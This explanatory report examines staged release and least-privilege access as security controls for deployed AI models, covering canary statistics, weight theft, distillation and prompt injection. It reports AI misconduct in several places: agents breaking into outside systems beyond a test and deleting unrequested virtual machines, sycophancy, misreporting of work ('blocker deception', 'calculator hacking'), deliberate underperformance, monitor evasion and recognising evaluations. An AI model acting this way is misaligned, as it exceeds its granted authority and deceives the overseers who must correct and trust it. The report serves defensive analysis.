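# Staged release and least-privilege access as security controls for deployed AI models

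## What the two controls do and which threats they face

Staged release and least privilege control who can use a deployed AI model and for what. In a staged release, the developer makes a new model or version available in steps and checks how it behaves before each one. Least privilege gives each person and program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Both ideas predate their use in AI. Software companies try new code on a few users before releasing it to everyone, and computer scientists had written down the rule of least privilege by 1975. The controls matter more for AI models because the same model can debug a program or help break into one, and because its developers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

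### One request, from login to log

A Google-supported study from the British defence institute RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), distinguishes the model from the system that contains it. The model is the network, whose weights are a very large file of numbers learned in training. Most security controls act on the system, which consists of the model, its interface, data connections and safety filters, and the setting in which people use it.

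*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the methods of ordinary computer security to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. In one example, a software engineer asks an agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab saying that the work is done. GitLab is a website where programmers store code and keep lists of open tasks.

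A user's request starts at her account, which records who she is and which model versions and capabilities she may use. She holds the password. If her employer is the developer's customer, it opens and closes accounts for its staff. The developer, or a company that resells the model, decides what accounts like hers can access. The request then goes through an interface, which may be the developer's own chat window or software the customer built on the developer's API, the channel through which other programs send requests to the model. Whoever runs the interface can cap the number of requests and switch features off.

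Refusals are trained into the model's weights. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and can block either. Account checks look across many requests from the same user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abusers to safeguard Astra. OpenAI judges that this model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

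The weights are stored on the computers of a host, which may be the developer or a cloud company. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer or any safeguards outside the weights.

The model cannot open GitLab itself, so for this request it outputs a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a web page to open or a form to fill in. A program on the engineer's laptop, or on a server run by her employer or the developer, reads the call and carries it out with her login. The program returns the page to the model as text, including anything strangers have written under issue 745. These steps repeat until the comment is posted. Logs record some or all of this. The developer, host and customer may each keep their own logs, but some customers arrange for zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts and outputs.

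One company may run nearly every part of the system except the engineer's laptop. At the other extreme, a person who downloads an open-weight model (one with publicly available weights) runs every part alone. Many deployments fall in between, with cloud hosts, contractors, outside evaluators or customers running some of the parts. Who runs each part matters for security because a control works only if that party applies it.

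### Staged release, by share of traffic and by choice of users

A version is a fixed set of weights plus its safeguards and settings, so a new classifier makes a new version even if the weights are unchanged. A developer can stage a version's release in two ways.

One way to stage a release is by share of traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large software services, defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, and then evaluating it. A small share of ordinary requests goes to the new version while the rest stay with the old one, and the operators compare the two. If the new version does well, they widen its share. If it does badly, they return everyone to the old version, which is called a rollback. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report Waze's own estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its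 navigation services. That estimate concerns ordinary software, where a fault often shows up as a crash or a slow page, whereas a language model that has become slightly more willing to help write malware produces no error message.

The other way to stage a release is for the developer to choose which users get access first, such as researchers, security firms or vetted companies, and let others in later. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities before extending it to more defenders.

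Releasing a model to a random share of traffic serves a different purpose from releasing it to a hand-picked group, though the two are easy to confuse. A random share resembles the whole body of users, which makes the comparison informative, but it also includes criminals in the usual proportion, and those outside it can simply wait or open more accounts. A hand-picked group keeps most criminals out for a time. However, its members are unusual, so a fault that only a bored teenager or a hospital billing department would trigger may go unseen until the general release.

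AI developers took up staging in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI held the larger versions back longest because they wrote more coherent text. It also gave four research organisations early access to study misuse, detection and bias, under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. The delay was meant to let OpenAI learn from the small versions before releasing the large ones, and to give everybody else time to get used to machine-written text. However, each public release put weights on the internet for anyone to download, so OpenAI could not roll it back.

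Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later placed staging among six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through an API, downloadable and fully open. More open access helps outside research and audits but makes risks harder to control. She expects serious research between stages to take weeks or months, and sometimes years. Stability AI had less time with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It first offered access to a hosted copy and planned to publish the weights afterwards, but somebody leaked them 12 days later.

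### Least privilege and its three objects

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is one of the paper's eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints for a university course in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They added that it reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

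Two other principles on the same page help put the rule into practice. Access should depend on explicit permission, so that a person or program nobody considered gets no access. The system should also check every access to every object, even if it allowed a similar one a minute ago.

Least privilege applies to three things in an AI system, starting with the model's user. A security researcher might need help breaking into browsers, but a tax adviser does not. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) applied this idea to AI. Under structured access, the developer lets people interact with a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them the model itself. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are technical, such as the model's training. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical text in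 the training data and turn away users who want the model for diagnosis.

Least privilege also applies to the people and programs that can reach the weights. Shevlane pairs his use controls with controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its restrictions. Reading and writing the weights need separate permissions, since anyone who can read them can copy them, and anyone who can write to them can plant a change that affects every later user. How much access someone should get depends on their work. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators: sending queries and reading the answers, seeing part of the internals, and having the full weights and training data. An evaluator who only sends queries may mistake why the model answered as it did, so some tests need the deeper levels.

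Agents are the last object, and the hardest to fit to the 1975 rule of least privilege. For the GitLab request, Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that the agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the engineer's browser session. A phone app's maker can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's proper permissions are unknown until the user states the task, and they change if she then asks for a summary of the issue. Wiping the agent's memory before the new task is safe but loses useful context. Keeping it means drawing up new permissions while the memory contains text from strangers.

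The model also cannot be relied on to enforce its own access limits. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical checkpoint that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time; an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. They want predictable checks outside the model to back up its decisions, but they consider where to put them an open research problem. Checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps. For example, a browser agent's calls may be single clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little about what it is doing, so one system they describe checks the messages between the browser and the website instead.

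Much of this depends on the developer, or someone acting with it, keeping control of the weights. Shevlane argues that a model is both a tool and a piece of information, and that a developer can lend out the tool without giving away the information. Information alone is hard to ration. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Shevlane points out that users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer that hosts its model can still do after release: monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

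Solaiman and Shevlane both take seriously the objection that restricting access concentrates power in the companies that decide who gets it. Shevlane replies that developers need not make these decisions themselves; they could hand them to others, or governments could regulate them. OpenAI made the decisions for the GPT-2 and Astra releases.

### Seven threats

OpenAI groups the dangers of a model like Astra into two pathways: malicious use by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Splitting them further by what the attacker starts with helps in choosing controls, though two of the seven threats below have no attacker.

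A malicious user starts with the same account and text box as any other customer and wants help that the safeguards should refuse. The usual method is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help anyway. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even by OpenAI's own figures, then, about one request in twelve was not refused, and the other layers have to deal with those. Solaiman and colleagues sorted malicious users into three groups, which are the curious and unskilled, people able to build a harmful product such as a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. They found the last group much the hardest to observe.

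Someone who uses a stolen or borrowed account wants its owner's access rights. In August 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, thieves took the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to extract large volumes of data. Borrowing is harder to detect. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their passwords or screens. A contractor who still has access after the job ends poses a similar risk.

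Theft of weights begins with access to a system near the file, for example through an insider's login or a flaw in the host's software. How far a thief gets from there depends on skill and money. The thief wants a working copy that no developer can monitor or switch off. Developers can also lose control of weights through carelessness. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate restrictions on the files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

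Distillation copies a model's abilities without a break-in: an attacker with ordinary access sends the model many queries and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models by abusing the API. Hurel and colleagues count distillation as a form of model theft, which is fair because the result is similar. But it requires largely different defences from theft of the model file, since protecting the file doesn't stop an attacker who only queries the model.

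Prompt injection does not require an account. The attacker puts text where an agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in an issue tracker, to make the agent use its owner's access on the attacker's behalf. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data to an outside server. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often group them together, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

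An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved, by reaching past the tools and credentials it was given in order to finish its task. This happened at OpenAI when agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built simulated tests with tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These rates measure how the models behave in OpenAI's simulations without their safeguards active.

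Finally, a change that the developer made on purpose may make a new version faulty, so that it gives wrong answers, opens a new weakness, or gets in the way of honest work. Safeguards can be the faulty part. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

### Which control works against which threat

When the developer hosts the model and agents work outside the developer's network, the controls apply to the threats roughly as follows. These are inferences from how each control works, not measured rates.

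| Threat | Staged release by share of traffic | Staged release by choice of users | Least privilege for users | Least privilege for weights | Least privilege for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Does nothing | Delays | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Stolen or borrowed account | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Limits |
| Theft of weights | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents casual theft, delays a capable thief | Does nothing |
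| Distillation | Does nothing | Delays | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Prompt injection | Does nothing | Delays | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents acts outside the permissions, limits the rest |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents acts outside the permissions, limits the rest |
| Faulty new version | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |

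Staged release does not protect against theft of weights because the weights are on a server before the first outside user logs in, and they are the same file however many people use the model. Limits on agents do not stop a malicious user, who can copy the model's answer and run it with his own tools. Giving selected users access first delays prompt injection only if it withholds a new tool or ability from everyone else, because people waiting for access keep using an older agent that reads the same poisoned pages.

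"Prevents" appears three times, each time with a qualification. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if something it read tells it to, as long as a program outside the model enforces the restriction and has no flaw the agent could exploit. The agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. A tricked agent allowed to write only in one comment box might post something false or confidential there, but it cannot delete the files in the code repository.

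### Why delay and smaller damage are worth having

This table is consistent with what Saltzer and Schroeder found in earlier computer systems. They wrote that systems that prevent every unauthorised act had proved extremely difficult to build, and that in penetration exercises on many general-purpose computers, users had obtained unauthorised information every time. They attributed the difficulty to the negative nature of the requirement, since a designer has to close every path when an intruder needs only one. Language models make the problem worse because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, nobody can prove that such a model will always enforce a rule.

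If some attacks will succeed, it matters how much harm each one can do. Harm grows with the number of people exposed, the access that the attacker or fault can use, and the time until someone notices and acts. Staged release and least-privilege access limit these quantities. If a service has a million users and the developer gives a bad version to 1% of them, then rolls it back after a day, the fault reaches 10,000 people instead of a million. A thief who steals a login that expires that night and opens one project can do less harm than one who steals a permanent login to every project. The two controls also make logging and revocation more useful, because more of the harm can still be prevented when someone detects the problem.

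The value of delay depends on how people use the time. If a software company uses a model to find and repair a flaw before criminals get an equally capable model, the delay prevents those criminals from ever using that flaw on repaired systems. If nobody repairs anything, the criminals just start later.

The time gained by staged release also runs out, because other developers catch up. During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University each replicated the model independently. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. It is also hard to tell afterwards what the delay achieved. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during those months, which fits equally well with staging having helped and with GPT-2 never having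 been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation for less skilled attackers, but admitted that they could not see what governments and serious criminal groups were doing.

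## Releasing a new version in stages to catch faults

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw a bad version, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2 after publishing it. This makes it worthwhile to look for faults while few people are using a new version. *Staged release*, a forum post about practice at AI laboratories, notes that the term has no precise meaning for models that people reach only through an API. It may mean first releasing a weaker version, admitting only a few users, or leaving out features such as fine-tuning (further training by a customer). According to the post, staging probably adds little at a laboratory that already tests its models well, resists jailbreaks and monitors use, but no laboratory seemed to do all of this very well.

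### The steps, and what stops a release at each

A new version can go through five steps: offline tests, internal use, outside testing, a canary stage and full release. Developers may overlap them or skip some.

In offline tests, the developer runs the version on prompts it has written or collected. It measures how often the version answers correctly, refuses what it should refuse and follows its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), before releasing GPT-6 Astra the company re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, and tested whether the model would lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic browser and office environments. A bad result stops the release if managers agreed on a limit beforehand; otherwise somebody has to argue for stopping. Because nobody depends on the version yet, the developer can simply return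 to an earlier saved copy of the weights or train further.

Next, staff use the version for their own work. Their tasks are longer and messier than test prompts, and their agents have real files and credentials. The developer reviews the agents' actions as well as staff complaints. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it monitors complete records of what such models do, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). If something goes wrong, the developer stops the agents and returns staff to the old version. When OpenAI put one model back into internal use, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Some security teams would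 disagree about one of the missed cases, in which the model, without a good reason, logged in to its user's other machines and tried to log in to some belonging to other employees.

Outside testers may have methods that the developer lacks and suspect faults that it has not considered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The developer decides whether the testers' findings are serious enough to delay the release. It can withdraw the version by closing the testers' accounts, unless they have the model's weights. Selected customers can also find faults at this step, though developers often give them early access mainly so that defenders have a head start over attackers.

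In the canary stage, a program called a router sends perhaps 1% of accounts to the new version and the rest to the old one. The developer compares the two groups on countable events such as thumbs-down ratings, failed tool calls, refusals and classifier alarms. It should decide in advance how large a difference will end the trial, because a team that wants to launch can explain away almost any result afterwards. To roll back, the operators set the router to send everyone to the old version. This can be quick because the old version is still running and serving the other 99% of accounts.

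Once every user has the new version, the developer no longer has a comparison group and has to judge the new version against records of the old one. Monitoring continues after full release. OpenAI, for instance, monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour. Rollback may take longer at this point, because the developer may have reassigned the computers that ran the old version. Rollback also can't undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The developer can often act faster by tightening a classifier or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it puts before each conversation. But the patched version is also new, and in an emergency the developer may release it to everyone at once, skipping the stages.

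### What developers disclose

Outsiders see little of this process. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of disclosure, including the stages of a model's release, risk thresholds, change logs, outside testing before release, and the rules for numbering and retiring versions. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, though the index's items and list of companies had changed between the two years.

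Wan and colleagues also found that companies often publish the results of risk tests without enough detail for anyone else to repeat them. Similarly, a company can describe its release stages without saying how large the canary share was, how long it lasted or what result would have ended it. A customer would need those details to work out which faults the stage could have found.

### How many requests it takes to see a rare fault

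Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of requests, and each request is independent of the others. One request passes without the fault with probability 1 − p, and n requests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that the fault occurs at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that occurs once in a million requests has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in an offline test of 100,000 requests, but a 95% chance of appearing in three million. As a rule of thumb, a developer needs about 3/p requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs with probability p per request. If a test of n requests produces no failures, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in n.

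Users send far more requests than testers do. If a service handles a billion requests a day, a 1% canary stage receives 10 million of them. A fault that affects one request in a million will almost certainly occur on the first day of that stage, causing about 10 failures, compared with about 1,000 a day under full release.

Somebody also has to notice the failure, and most users will not report a wrong answer that looks right. If a fault causes one failure per million requests and a monitor catches 1% of failures, the developer needs about 300 million requests for a 95% chance of catching one, compared with three million if the monitor caught every failure.

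| With a fault rate of one in a million | 1% canary stage | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Failures a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Failures caught a day | 0.1 | 10 |
| Time to a 95% chance of catching one | 30 days | 7 hours |
| Failures by that time | 300 | 300 |
| Further failures if rollback takes another day | 10 | 1,000 |

With this monitor, a canary stage of one week has only about an even chance of catching a single failure. The number of failures before the first catch is also the same in both columns. A smaller share of traffic slows the failures and their discovery equally, so it does not reduce the harm done before someone notices. It reduces the harm done afterwards, while engineers confirm the problem and roll back. To reduce the earlier harm, the developer needs a better monitor. One that caught 10% of failures would reach the 95% mark after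 about 30 failures instead of 300. (A small share does help from the start if the evidence arrives late, for example when customers take a week to find an error in their accounts.)

False alarms make faults even harder to catch. If the monitor also flags one harmless request in 100,000, the canary stage produces about 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten days. A reviewer would dismiss about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, and may well dismiss the true one too.

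Many faults are also present in the old version, so the developer has to detect an increase in how often they occur. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 requests and the new one in 15. By the standard calculation, the developer needs about 780,000 requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A canary stage of this size receives that many in under two hours, but a person or a program has to grade all of them. The number needed in practice is higher because requests from the same account resemble one another.

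### Forecasting faults from earlier conversations

Developers can gather some evidence of faults before any user sees the new version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that OpenAI now uses. The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new version then wrote the next reply. Other models searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. These counts served as forecasts that the researchers could compare with the same counts from real traffic after release.

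OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 7. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Realism also made the tests harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but recognised nearly all of the conventional tests.

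The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new version will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially, which are the cases that matter for a release decision. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers blame differences between the simulated and real environments more than changes in what users asked, which is encouraging because engineers can work on the first problem more easily than the second.

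OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is again 9.5%. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct the estimate for the bias. That would help if developers can guess which conversations are risky, but not if the danger appears only when the model gains an ability that did not exist when the old conversations took place.

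A low failure rate can still produce many failures on a large service. OpenAI forecast that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. At that rate, about one reply in 2,150 would break the policy, or 466,000 a day on a service that handles a billion requests daily. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply mainly to ordinary chat.

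Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, drawing on the original records and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model then tried to identify the real record in pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all the extra information, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

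In a simulation of this kind before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the user had authorised deleting three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

### Why the formula fails for attacks

The formula assumes that each request has the same small chance of triggering the fault. That is reasonable for a slip in arithmetic, but not for a jailbreak, because attackers choose their requests. Ordinary users might type an oddly worded jailbreak once in a trillion requests, so a week-long canary stage with 10 million requests a day would have a 0.007% chance of including it. If an attacker then found it by trying thousands of variations and posted it on a forum, a thousand people could use it the next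 day. The canary stage would have given an accurate estimate of how often people type the jailbreak by accident, but that estimate doesn't predict how often they will use it deliberately.

Vetting early users makes jailbreaks even harder to find during a staged release. A bank's security team, for example, mostly wants to get its work done and has a contract and a reputation to lose, so it has little reason to try to make the model write ransomware. If the team reports no jailbreaks after a month, the developer has learned that legitimate customers rarely need one. To learn about attacks, the developer has to pay people to search for them or write programs that do, and it should count their attempts separately from ordinary traffic.

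A fault can also depend on a trigger, such as a date, a phrase or a tool that the developer has not connected yet. Only requests containing the trigger count towards n. If there are none, the chance of seeing the fault is zero, even after a billion requests.

A fault might also appear only when the model is not being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, more tests of the same sort only add to the false reassurance. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. These findings came mostly from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't measure how often Astra does these things. They still matter for forecasting, because Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception.

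### GPT-4o: a canary stage that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 2 May, OpenAI said that several changes had each seemed beneficial on their own but had probably combined to make the model sycophantic, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

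OpenAI's offline tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the version because of the favourable results. By Sunday, 27 April, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

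OpenAI's A/B test failed to catch the sycophancy because it measured whether users approved, and flattery raises approval. The sample was large enough, since sycophancy appeared in so many replies that a few hundred requests would have contained plenty of examples. The most useful warning came from a few people who had no numbers to support it. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to let volunteers try some versions before release.

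### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had abandoned the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, expected in October, after internal tests found safety and alignment problems. According to Bloomberg (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. An approval score like the one for GPT-4o might well have missed both faults, since a user who gets a finished task and a confident summary has no reason to complain.

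OpenAI held back only part of its 6.1 line. On 26 October, it published a safety report for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids a tempting but off-limits target.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about 6.1. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in thezvi's blog review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this fault, which it calls "blocker deception". The fault is close to one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back 6.1, but OpenAI evidently judged it tolerable this time. The summary compares 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved 6.1,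 so outsiders cannot tell from it how much OpenAI repaired in those seven weeks.

The tests also caught a regression in the new model, which had become easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted what it refuses before release. Other results reduce confidence in the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI's tests also showed little progress in biology, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. The model may have noticed OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed, as thezvi suspects, but different tests of the same ability often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

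### Versions that may never leave the company

On 24 November, a week after the 6.2 release, Axios reported that some models might never go beyond internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

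Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a tenth of the staff or most of it. The article contains no test results for the models. Part of it agrees with what OpenAI has published. The sources describe models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for their monitors, and OpenAI reported in September that Astra could evade its monitors when told to. Neither company denied the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

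Anthropic is right about that. If a version never goes beyond internal use, the company's staff and agents become its permanent users, often with more access to code and credentials than any customer has. The company also loses the large volume of requests that makes a canary stage informative. If staff sent 100,000 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a million would take about a month to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once. A monitor that catches 1% of failures could take years to catch the first one.

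## Giving defenders a model before everyone else

A developer that considers a model's ability too dangerous for general release can give the model to defenders first, rather than keep it inside the company, where it cannot help outsiders secure a hospital or a bank. In 2026, the ability that raised this concern was finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an attacker do something the software's owner never allowed. Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. An attacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, while a defender writes a patch to correct the code and gets people to install it.

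### The head-start window

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the aim of the company's programme as giving defenders a window of time to find and fix flaws before similar models become generally available or reach malicious actors. The window opens when defenders get access. Its length in days is:

W = min(R, L, C)

R is the time until the developer releases the ability to everyone, L is the time until the model leaks, and C is the time until attackers can use a rival or open-weight model of equal ability. The developer chooses R and can make an early leak less likely by guarding the weights and the accounts, but it has almost no influence over C.

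Whether a window is long enough depends on how fast people repair software. Suppose defenders find a set of flaws by day 20, the software's makers ship fixes by day 65, and half of all installations have the fixes by day 95. A 120-day window would close with at least half of the installations protected. A 60-day window would close five days before any fix ships, so attackers would get an equal model while every installation is still vulnerable.

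For the other cases, suppose that half of the remaining installations update every 30 days once the fixes are out. If the window lasts W days, and W is at least 65, the share of installations protected when it closes is 1 − 0.5^((W − 65)/30).

| Length of window (illustrative) | Installations protected when it closes |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 0% |
| 90 days | 44% |
| 120 days | 72% |
| 210 days | 96% |

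If the makers took 90 days instead of 45 to write the fixes, a 120-day window would protect only about a fifth of installations. A model that found every flaw on the first day would save at most 20 days, so slow repair is a bigger problem than slow discovery in this example.

The example is too pessimistic about software that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can install a fix without waiting for customers. It also assumes, too optimistically, that defenders find every flaw that attackers would later find with an equal model. Attackers can also keep working during the window with models that are already available. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own supporting software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

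OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early case of C arriving before R, because the Brown University students published their similar model before OpenAI had finished releasing its own. OpenAI wanted to give society time to adjust, which is a much vaguer goal than patching software. Researchers could study machine-written propaganda and build detectors for it, but there was no equivalent of a patch for the people who might read it, so it was never clear how much time would be enough.

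### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models put a rough upper limit on the window, because once they catch up, anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. In the example, a window of that length, about 120 to 210 days, would be enough to protect 72% to 96% of installations.

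These lags are weaker evidence than they look. RUSI says the widely cited figures lack solid proof and that some open-weight models are approaching the best systems on cyber benchmarks, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest reasoning about exploits. An average lag also obscures the case that matters most to defenders, in which a single open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking arrives early.

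A competitor's closed model could end the defenders' head start sooner, but only if attackers can get it to help them. By November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all restricting their models' strongest cyber abilities, so each company's restrictions made the others' more useful. One competitor with weak safeguards could undo that benefit for all three.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.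 Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, reports that an online chat group also gained access on the day of the model's debut, allegedly without malicious intent.

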